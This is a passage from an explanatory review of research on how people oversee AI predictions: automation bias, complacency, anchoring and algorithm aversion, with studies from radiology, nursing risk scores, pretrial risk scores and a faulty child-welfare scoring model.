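| The model's on 500 sharp scans, the radiologist's on the rest | 740 |
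| The model's on 400 sharp and 100 blurred scans, the radiologist's on the rest | 620 |

The last row shows what the radiologist actually does. She follows the model on 500 scans, whereas the ideal decision-maker would follow it on 600. Even the best choice of 500 scans would give 740 correct decisions instead of 820, so she loses 80 by relying on the model too little. Guo and colleagues call this the *reliance loss*. She loses another 120 by following the model on the wrong scans, which they call the *discrimination loss*. (They divide both by 160, the most that she could gain over always following the model.)

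The two losses have different remedies. If operators misjudge how accurate the model is overall, Guo and colleagues suggest telling them its accuracy on test cases. If operators know the overall accuracy but cannot tell which predictions to follow, better displays or incentives may help. The framework assumes that the operator considers every prediction, so it does not cover predictions that the operator ignores.

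### Do people and models do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When the task was to choose between fixed options, g for the second comparison was −0.27.

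The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. Combinations beat both people and AI where people were better than AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than AI where AI was better (g = −0.54). One group of experiments used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

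For every 100 hotel reviews, people overrode four more correct predictions than wrong ones. In the bird task, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This is a problem for anyone who relies on human oversight, because organisations tend to introduce models where they expect them to outperform staff.

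The average does not predict what would happen on a particular ward, because the results varied enormously and many participants were students or online workers rather than professionals. Chance also slightly inflates the score used for comparison, because it is the better of the people's and the AI's scores, chosen after both were known. Where law or safety rules out using AI alone, the improvement over people alone may be more relevant.

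In October 2026 the same researchers published a larger synthesis in *AutoAnalysis*, covering 1,955 results from 420 papers on experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The agreement with the earlier synthesis is still notable because the two share almost no studies.

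### What makes a check effective

Suppose an operator has time to check only a share s of predictions and follows the rest. Each check exposes a share d of wrong predictions and mistakenly rejects a share w of right ones. Then c = s × d and 1 − r = s × w, and the operator changes the accuracy by

s × [(1 − a) × d − a × w]

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and an operator checks a third of its predictions. The operator corrects 90% of the wrong predictions they check, but also wrongly changes 15% of the correct ones. Overall, the operator corrects 30% of the model's errors and keeps 95% of its correct predictions, so the team is right 88.5% of the time. If the agency gives the operator time to check two-thirds of the predictions, the operator corrects 60% of the errors but keeps only 90% of the correct predictions, and team accuracy drops to 87%. With this model and this rate of correcting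 errors, more checking helps only if the operator wrongly changes fewer than 10% of the correct predictions they check.

Time pressure mainly reduces s. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists time pressure, training and the speed of interaction among the influences on reliance, and cites research that links harder tasks to stronger over-reliance. Ahmed and colleagues warn that people who decide under pressure may accept outputs without taking real control of them. Parasuraman and Riley say that workload and the automation's reliability and consistency affect how well people monitor it.

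Independent evidence affects d and w. A nurse who takes a patient's temperature herself will discover that the software misread a Fahrenheit value. A doctor who reads only the record that an intruder altered has no independent evidence. Even good evidence about one patient will not reveal skew or bias.

An explanation of how the model reached its prediction is a poor substitute for such evidence. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concludes that explanations rarely help people outperform the AI alone. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the questionnaire study, people who used the underlying evidence more said they were less willing to rely on the system, while those who used its explanations more said they were more willing, but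 this correlation does not show which came first.

Someone who judges a case before seeing the prediction has an opinion to compare it with, but may cling to that opinion even when it is wrong. Early experience with a system can also affect later decisions. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people reviewed a simulated image classifier's labels for 25 pictures before reviewing more. Those who had at first seen only pictures the classifier labelled with high confidence changed fewer of the later labels and trusted the system more. Introducing a hospital alarm with a few textbook cases could affect nurses in the same way.

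Iuzzolino and colleagues also tried seven displays, ranging from no information about uncertainty to numbers, bar charts and scatter plots. The display influenced how often people changed labels, but its effect depended on which pictures they had seen first. In the 2024 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. A confidence figure must be well calibrated to help an operator choose which predictions to check. On the ward, only half of a group of patients with an average score of 80% deteriorated, so displaying the scores would encourage nurses to accept false alarms as well as correct ones.

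Several remedies improve c at the expense of r. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports this trade-off for *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they can accept a prediction, for example by having them make their own decision first. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) found the same trade-off with an AI system that played devil's advocate instead of recommending an answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on language models, describes three interventions that each reduced over-reliance in some conditions but generally failed to make reliance more appropriate.

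Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a forced pause raises c from 30% to 50% and lowers r from 95% to 92%. Team accuracy then rises from 75.5% to 79.4% if the model is right 70% of the time, but falls from 88.5% to 87.8% if the model is right 90% of the time.

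## Overtrust

A nurse who trusts the ward alarm too much can make two kinds of error. An error of *commission* is acting on a wrong prediction, such as sending a stable patient to intensive care because the score is high. An error of *omission* is missing something the system failed to flag, perhaps by skipping a bedside check because no alarm has sounded. Researchers who test language models use the same terms for what a model wrongly recommends or leaves out, but here they refer to the person's errors.

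Neither error is overtrust if the nurse would have made it without the alarm. Suppose nurses on their normal rounds would recognise 25 of the 40 deteriorations the alarm misses, but recognise only 10 when they rely on the alarm. Overtrust then accounts for 15 of the 30 deteriorations that both the alarm and the nurses miss. The alarm can still be worth having. If the nurses would also recognise 100 of the 160 deteriorations the alarm detects, they would find 125 of the 200 on their own. With the alarm they find 170, provided they act every time it sounds.

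Researchers usually call these errors *automation bias*, which means giving a system's output too much weight against other evidence. *Complacency* is the related habit of watching a system less closely than its reliability warrants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, finds evidence of automation bias in several settings, including medical diagnosis. It adds that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

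The measured rate of automation bias also depends on how researchers count it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's estimate. They counted automation bias only when a wrong AI estimate overturned a correct answer, and found a rate of about 7%. Earlier medical studies that counted this way found 6% to 11%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counts every answer that matches a wrong AI suggestion, including mistakes the residents would have made alone.

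### Why people stop checking

A check takes time, so it makes sense only if errors are likely enough. If a check costs one unit of effort and always finds the error, and an error that nobody catches costs 50, checking pays as long as the chance of an error is above 1/50, or 2%. Suppose the nurse starts with no idea how reliable the system is and, after n correct predictions in a row, puts the chance that the next one is wrong at

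1 / (n + 2)

which is a standard rule for this situation. After 10 correct predictions her estimate is 8%. After 48 it is 2%, and by her own reckoning she can stop checking.

Once she stops checking the scores, she gets no more evidence about errors, even though she has been neither lazy nor careless. Her estimate of the error rate will stay at 2% even if new blood-pressure monitors then skew the scores. She also can't infer much about unusual patients from a good record with typical ones.

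Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured how trust affects acceptance of wrong advice. Doctors each diagnosed 30 synthetic patients. For each patient, they chose a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI assistant's prediction and confidence, made a final choice and learned the correct diagnosis. They then rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the wrong diagnoses that contradicted their own first choice, compared with 8% when it was lower. The study did not randomize trust, so doctors who trusted the assistant may have differed in other ways, such as how sure they were of their own diagnoses.

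In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) assigned early experience at random and found no effect. They had 2,784 online workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The first three figures were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half, but both groups did about equally well on the next seven. Three examples may be too few to change anyone's habits. Iuzzolino and colleagues, who did find an effect, showed people 25 pictures first.

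Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a figure. Half of the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the rest only had to mark it as incorrect. Those who had to enter a correction rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result as evidence that effort contributes to automation bias. But these workers also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. This difference in accuracy disappeared in a model that took account of the workers' characteristics. Greater reluctance to reject figures would still be dangerous on a ward where a missed error does far more harm than a needless correction.

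### Responsibility and unused skills

People may also check less because the decision no longer feels entirely theirs. A nurse who wrongly overrides an alarm has to explain herself, but if she follows a wrong alarm, she can blame the system. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments give it little direct support. In the study by Beck and colleagues, offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. However, the bonus was worth less than one pound, which is a weak substitute for being held responsible for a patient's death.

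Some laws are meant to keep a person responsible for the decision. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026) lists a rule that forbids American Medicare Advantage insurers from denying a hospital admission based on an algorithm alone, and a California statute that requires a licensed physician to review whether care is medically necessary. Such rules guarantee that somebody signs the decision, but not that this person examines the case as carefully as they would have without the algorithm.

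Skills decay over a longer period. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that people keep only by practising them, and automation takes away that practice. The operator therefore has to step in when the job is hardest, with little recent experience. Monitoring is also difficult because even a motivated person cannot stay attentive for long when almost nothing happens. The safety driver in Uber's fatal test-car crash of 2018 had this kind of job.

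The experiments in this section cannot measure such decay because their participants judged at most 50 cases each. But several compare people with different amounts of experience, and more experienced people generally follow wrong advice less often. If clinicians who train with AI get less practice at judging cases unaided, a hospital could gradually lose the people who are best at catching the AI's errors.

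### Advice as an anchor

People can also take advice into account on every case and still be misled. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to a figure one has already seen. Researchers measure its strength by the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 30% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people gave outside advice an average weight of about 0.3, and a study in which general practitioners gave an AI system's cancer-risk estimates a weight of 0.54. In their own experiment, the AI estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate.

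Averaging the two estimates is sensible if they are independent and about equally good, but it does harm when one of them is badly wrong. If the pathologist's 30% is correct and the AI system shows 70%, a weight of 0.5 moves her to 50%, an error of 20 percentage points that she would not have made alone. Under time pressure, the experts gave more weight to the AI estimate. They did not abandon correct answers more often, but when they did, they ended up further from the truth.

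Advice can also change where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of radiologists who read breast X-rays with an AI system. When the system missed a cancer, the radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This omission error begins before radiologists weigh the evidence, because they have looked at the cancer too little to judge it.

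### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The figures reviewers quote most often come from a study of commission errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

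| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the correct rating when the suggestion was wrong, but experience made almost no difference when it was right. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated the suspicion of cancer.

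These differences are too large to be due to chance, but they overstate the damage the suggestions did. Every reading came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how often the same radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms correctly on their own. Choosing a BI-RADS category is also partly a matter of judgement, and a radiologist unsure between two neighbouring categories may reasonably let the system decide. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the experiment measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, not to a tool they use every day.

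*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine readers' judgments of 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI system marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The study had too few readers in each group to establish that experts are unaffected by automation bias, and Dratsch's results suggest that they are affected.

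Radiology dominates both this research and the market for AI-enabled medical devices. Baser counts 1,614 such devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by September 2026, 1,230 of them in radiology.

### Nurses and misleading risk scores

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested a tool much like the ward alarm and described the experiment in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for every patient. They always saw the patient's data, and in some cases they also saw a predicted chance of an emergency, annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both.

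Morey and his colleagues measured how much more concern people expressed for patients who had an emergency than for those who did not. This gap was 53% to 67% larger than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% smaller when they were most misleading. For example, if unaided nurses rated emergencies three points higher than other cases, a 60% increase would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decrease would eliminate it, and a 120% decrease would mean that nurses were slightly more concerned about the patients who had no emergency.

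An average over all cases would hide this. If every prediction were either very accurate, with a gain of 60%, or very misleading, with a loss of 108%, the tool would improve the average gap as long as fewer than about 36% of its predictions were misleading. A hospital that tested it on a typical mix of cases would see a benefit and might never examine the cases in which nurses overlooked an emergency. Morey and his colleagues therefore recommend testing people and AI together, with separate tests for cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly.

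The algorithm had trouble with some cases that nurses found easy on their own, so the nurses and the algorithm could in principle have corrected each other. But nurses who saw misleading predictions for those easy cases got the cases wrong. The researchers do not think the nurses were making less effort or deliberately leaving the decision to the machine, which counts against shifted responsibility as the explanation. They think the nurses could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and that the predictions changed how the nurses thought about the patients.

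The annotations made little difference when the screen also showed a prediction, even one that the highlighted data did not support. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the tool displayed its prediction as a solid red bar, which outweighed all the other information.

### A biased model with its reasoning on display

Regulators have hoped that clinicians would notice a flawed model if they could see what it was relying on. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary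 disease was a cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. A random half also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs, so a clinician who understood the maps had good reason to reject the prediction.

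Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it. Heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, which could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for that recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so heat maps may have lowered accuracy slightly further or undone more than half of the loss. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

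Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, so they had little chance of noticing a pattern. But three may be realistic, since a doctor who sees a few patients of a certain kind each week would take a long time to notice that a model gives them all the same prediction. The experiment is good evidence that clinicians pass on a biased model's errors, but weaker evidence about whether they could learn to recognise the bias with practice.

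### Errors that people catch

Whether people catch an error depends partly on what they need to know to recognize it. Beck and colleagues planted different kinds of errors in the emissions figures. Workers caught 82% of misspelled numbers, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They could find both kinds by comparing the figure with the table in front of them. They caught only 31% of the errors that they couldn't recognize without understanding the rules for which emissions count.

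People can check for errors of the first two kinds, as a nurse can check the Fahrenheit temperature on the ward with a thermometer. A missed diagnosis is often an error of the third kind, which looks consistent with everything on the screen. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. Overtrust is therefore likely to be worst where people most need a second opinion.

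Language models can give arguments for their advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured text makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. Srinivasan and Thomason provide some evidence. They had the language model GPT-4o write a short argument for every possible diagnosis, including the wrong ones, and randomly assigned doctors to groups. Doctors who always saw the argument for the assistant's choice made less accurate final decisions than doctors who saw only the choice and a confidence figure. The result is suggestive at best, because each group had only 20 doctors and there was no significance test for this comparison.

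A reader's confidence is also a poor sign that they have checked the AI's prediction. In the pathology experiment, experts who felt more confident while using AI relied on it more, whereas those who had been confident when working alone relied on it less. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for revising assessments after seeing AI output. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, not that they had found anything new in the image.

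### Remedies and their measured effects

Researchers have tested how well several remedies for overtrust work when the model's advice is wrong. The studies used different tasks and measures, so the effects below are not directly comparable.

| Remedy | Participants | Effect when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 457 clinicians | Accuracy 2.3 points higher, possibly by chance |
| Annotations beside the prediction | 462 nursing students and nurses | No significant change |
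| Bonus for accuracy | 2,784 online workers | No meaningful change |
| Reasons against the prediction, shown only at high trust | 20 or 30 people per group | Wrong advice accepted 10% to 23% less |
| Ten-second wait, imposed only at high trust | 30 people per group | Wrong advice accepted less |

The last two rows come from Srinivasan and Thomason, whose assistant adapted to the user's trust. When a person rated their trust above 8 out of 10, the assistant either added one or two reasons why its prediction might be wrong or made the person wait before deciding. The added reasons raised the accuracy of decisions made at high trust by 8% to 20%. Many other ways of making people think harder reduce overtrust but also make people reject more good advice. In this study, the combined rate of accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice fell by 19% to 36%, so people seem to have become better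 at telling good advice from bad.

Reasons against the prediction helped less when the assistant always showed them. When the assistant overstated its confidence, people who always saw these reasons did worse at high trust than people who never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop reading such messages closely when every prediction has one. If so, a warning that a hospital attaches to every score would probably help little.

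Adjusting to trust would be difficult on a ward. Participants in the experiment rated their trust after every case, which a busy nurse would not do, and the researchers could not infer trust accurately enough from behaviour alone. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, whereas ward staff may wait a day or longer. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, although Srinivasan and Thomason report that the effect also appeared in a test where a real language model gave the advice.

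Deciding before seeing the prediction does not prevent overtrust. All the participants in that study did so, and doctors with high trust still gave up their own diagnosis for a wrong one in about a quarter of such cases. No one saw the prediction first, so the study cannot show how much worse the results would have been without this step. All participants also saw a confidence figure, which was well calibrated for the doctors, but this did not prevent overtrust either.

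Warning people about a system's errors does not reliably make them more careful. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Seeing three wrong figures in a row at the start did not make Beck's workers more careful either. Training could still help if an instructor shows staff the cases where a system tends to fail and how to recognise them. A nurse who knows that the alarm misses patients taking a certain heart drug can check those patients, instead of having to check everyone or no one after a general warning.

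Organisations can also choose who does the checking. Among the 1,230 workers in Beck's study who had answered an earlier survey about AI, those with less favourable views of it were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, though they also rejected more correct ones. Sceptical reviewers are therefore better suited to tasks where missed errors do more harm than needless objections, such as confirming that no alarm was needed.

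### Whether experiments plant too many errors

One objection to these studies is that their systems were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The radiologists saw wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 mammograms. Half of the AI predictions shown to the clinicians in Jabbour's study came from a biased model, and the doctors' simulated assistant was wrong about 29% of the time. The results may apply poorly to a system that is right 99% of the time.

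How much this matters depends on the type of error. On the ward, 86% of alarms are false, so a nurse has more opportunities for commission errors than anyone in these experiments. But omission errors happen on days when a patient deteriorates without an alarm. Only 0.45% of patient-days without an alarm end in deterioration, a far lower rate than in any experiment described here.

Rare errors may be harder to catch, as Bainbridge's point about monitoring implies, but that would not necessarily make a reliable system more dangerous overall. Suppose a system makes 300 errors in 1,000 predictions and its operator catches half of them, so 150 get through. If a better system makes 10 errors in 1,000 predictions and the operator catches only one, 9 get through. Each of the better system's errors is more likely to cause harm, but there are far fewer of them. The danger is greater when a reliable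 system suddenly gets worse, because the operator may go on checking at the old rate.

There is little direct evidence on how the frequency of errors affects whether people catch them. In the emissions experiment, one group saw 4 wrong figures out of 10 and the other saw 7 out of 10, and both caught about the same share of the errors shown to both. Both error rates are far too high to show how people respond when errors are rare. In the Kenyan clinics described earlier, a more realistic case, harmful recommendations were much rarer than errors are in most experiments. Clinicians still kept 58% of them in their final notes, though they might have planned some of those treatments anyway.

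A proper test would show people the same errors at different frequencies, but it would be expensive. If only 1% of suggestions were wrong, 27 radiologists reading 40 mammograms each would see about 11 wrong suggestions in total, too few for a reliable measurement. Hospitals could collect the data more cheaply by occasionally inserting test cases with known answers into normal work, as long as no patient's treatment depended on them.

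Undertrust can be more common than overtrust, even when researchers plant many errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public on a task in which AI advice sometimes contradicted their first answer. One group switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%, but both rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice.

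## Distrust and ignoring

A nurse who dismisses a correct alarm helps the patient no more than one who never sees it. Over many alarms, though, distrust and inattention have different results. In 10,000 patient-days the ward alarm sounds 1,140 times, and 160 of those alarms are correct. Suppose two teams of nurses each respond to half of the alarms. The inattentive team responds whenever somebody happens to glance at the screen, while the distrustful team checks every patient's chart and dismisses the alarms that look implausible. The distrustful team's figures are hypothetical.

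| | Inattentive team | Distrustful team |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms answered | 80 of 160 | 130 of 160 |
| False alarms answered | 490 of 980 | 440 of 980 |
| Share of answered alarms that were correct | 14% | 23% |
| Deteriorations acted on | 80 of 200 | 130 of 200 |

The distrustful team acts on 50 more deteriorations for the same number of bedside visits, but it would do slightly better if it answered every alarm. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, as before, a nurse should dismiss an alarm only when its chance of being correct is below 5%. This team dismissed 570 alarms, of which 30 (5.3%) were correct.

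A hospital can use its records to examine whether nurses ignore alarms or consider and reject them. If nurses weigh each alarm, the ones they answer should be correct more often than the ones they leave, whereas inattention should produce no such difference. However, an alarm that led staff to prevent the predicted harm can look false in the records. The comparison also cannot identify a nurse who considers every alarm and rejects them all, so the hospital also needs a log of whether anybody opened the chart before dismissing the alarm. A nurse who clicks "dismiss" two seconds after an alarm appears has probably not considered it, although the dismissal may be logged as an override.

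Distrust and ignoring also need different remedies. People distrust a system because of what they believe about it, so better evidence of its accuracy may change their minds. People usually ignore a system because it gives them too many alarms and they have too little time. If the hospital installs a more accurate alarm, a distrustful nurse may notice the improvement, but a nurse who has stopped looking at the alarms will not.

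### Losing confidence after a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people. In three, participants used application data to predict business-school students' class rank. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Participants could earn money for accurate predictions, and they chose in advance whether a statistical model's predictions or a person's would count. That person was the participant in four experiments and someone else in the fifth. In four of the experiments, participants were randomly assigned to see the model's earlier results, the person's, both or neither before choosing.

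People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model's results and a person's, and for 610 of them (83%) the model had done better. Yet people who had seen both were among the least likely to choose the model. When Dietvorst and his colleagues counted only those who had seen the model do better, the effect was still statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

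Confidence ratings from the first experiment help explain this. On a five-point scale, people who had not seen the model's results rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 on average, and those who had seen them rated it at about 2.6. Average confidence in their own predictions stayed between 2.5 and 2.7, whether or not they had seen their own results. People who had seen the model's results were therefore about equally confident in the model and in themselves, but most chose their own predictions.

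In the business-school task, the model and people both predicted poorly. The model missed by about 22 percentile points on average, and people missed by 27 to 29. If the students' ranks were evenly spread, guessing 50 for everyone would have missed by only 25. Participants who lost confidence in the model had therefore correctly learned that the task was very hard, but they treated that as a reason to distrust only the model. The effect also appeared in the airline task, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

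Iuzzolino and colleagues cite research in which trust fell more after a wrong recommendation than it rose after a right one. If a wrong alarm reduces trust three times as much as a right one restores it, trust will decline unless at least three-quarters of the alarms are correct. One in seven alarms on the ward is correct.

The conditions in these experiments were quite different from those in a hospital. Participants were students and online workers with a few dollars at stake. They had to accept or reject the model's predictions, either as a whole set or for a single case, before seeing any of them, whereas a nurse can accept or reject each alarm as it sounds.

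### When people prefer an algorithm

Later experiments found the opposite preference. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice but attributed it either to other people or to an algorithm. The advice was an average of many people's estimates, so both descriptions were true. People guessing how heavy a stranger was from a photograph gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. The weights were 0.37 and 0.21 for predicting the popularity of songs, and 0.38 and 0.26 for predicting romantic attraction. The 119 researchers who tried to guess the result of the attraction experiment expected people to prefer human advice.

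The two sets of findings are compatible. As Logg and colleagues point out, people in Dietvorst's experiments who had seen no results chose the model more often than the human. The preference for algorithms also weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, which is the choice a nurse or judge faces. National security professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, so experience may help people reject wrong advice in one setting but lead them to discount good advice in another.

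*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a synthesis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, proposes that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than a human and see no need to tailor the decision to an individual. MIT Sloan gives as examples forecasting a product's sales and estimating when an artist made a painting. Where both conditions held, people modestly preferred AI (d = 0.27; d is much like Hedges' g). Otherwise they preferred humans, and the preference was stronger (d = −0.50). A ward alarm could easily fail the second condition, since nurses are supposed to treat patients as individuals.

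*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a synthesis of experiments with 76,142 participants, finds a small average aversion to AI among consumers (d = −0.21). It argues that this aversion depends on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. For example, the task participants are given can affect the result. According to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people generally prefer human advice when they have to decide whether to follow it, but not when they only evaluate its content. Consumers choosing for themselves are weak evidence about nurses, who have a duty to a patient, but if the finding also applies to professionals, it is another reason for a hospital not to rely on surveys of its nurses.

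Experts may also distrust only some kinds of advice from a system. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, which includes two randomised experiments and a field study in financial technology, reports that acceptance depended on what the AI advised. Investment experts believed that AI could use explicit knowledge well but were less confident that it could use tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. A nurse might similarly accept an alarm for a patient whose blood pressure is falling but reject one for a patient who looks well.

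The type of task may explain why research on radiologists mostly finds overtrust while research on forecasting often finds distrust. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, note that studies of automation bias mostly use diagnostic tasks, in which somebody could in principle already know the right answer. Studies of algorithm aversion mostly use predictions about the future, often about how people will behave. Some of these predictions will be wrong whoever makes them, so the operator will eventually see the system fail. Risk scores for defendants and families and the ward alarm belong to this second type.

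### Judges and risk scores

Many American judges see a score for the risk that a defendant released before trial will miss a court date or commit another offence. Reformers expected the scores to sharply reduce the number of people in jail. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite one evaluation that found no effect and another that found a much smaller reduction than supporters had hoped. Researchers largely attribute this to judges, who differ widely in how often they follow the scores.

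Overrides can also affect some groups more than others. In Kentucky, the gap between Black and white defendants widened after the state introduced risk scores, because judges in counties with more white residents followed the scores more often, and because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Testing the scores alone would not reveal this bias, since it comes from the judges' decisions.

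A study from Maryland suggests that judges catch some mistakes more readily than others. In the cases it examined, officials rather than machine-learning systems had miscalculated the recommended sentence. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discounted those that were mistakenly severe. If judges treated risk scores the same way, the errors that affected defendants would mostly be lenient ones.

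These findings do not establish whether overrides improved decisions on average. The selective labels problem affects evaluations of judges as much as evaluations of models, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if free. A judge may also override a score for good reasons that it does not cover, such as the effect of jail on a defendant's children.

### Child-welfare scores that a fault made wrong

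A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to test whether officials reject the predictions that are wrong. In August 2016 the county introduced a model to help its child-welfare hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. The model uses public records to estimate how likely a child is to be placed outside the home or reported again, and turns the estimates into a score from 1 to 20. If the placement score is 18 or higher, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the call.

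The county later discovered that the live system had been filling in zeros for some inputs. Most of the scores shown to workers were still correct or nearly so, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls in which workers had a real choice, then compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

The workers did use the model. Among calls that deserved the mandatory label according to the recalculated score, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%. But they also overrode the model, choosing not to investigate 34% of all the calls that carried the label and 43% of those that carried it by mistake.

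Workers did better with scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the second. These visits are independent evidence that many of the underestimated families needed help. The other comparisons measure only agreement with the recalculated score, which can also be wrong about a family.

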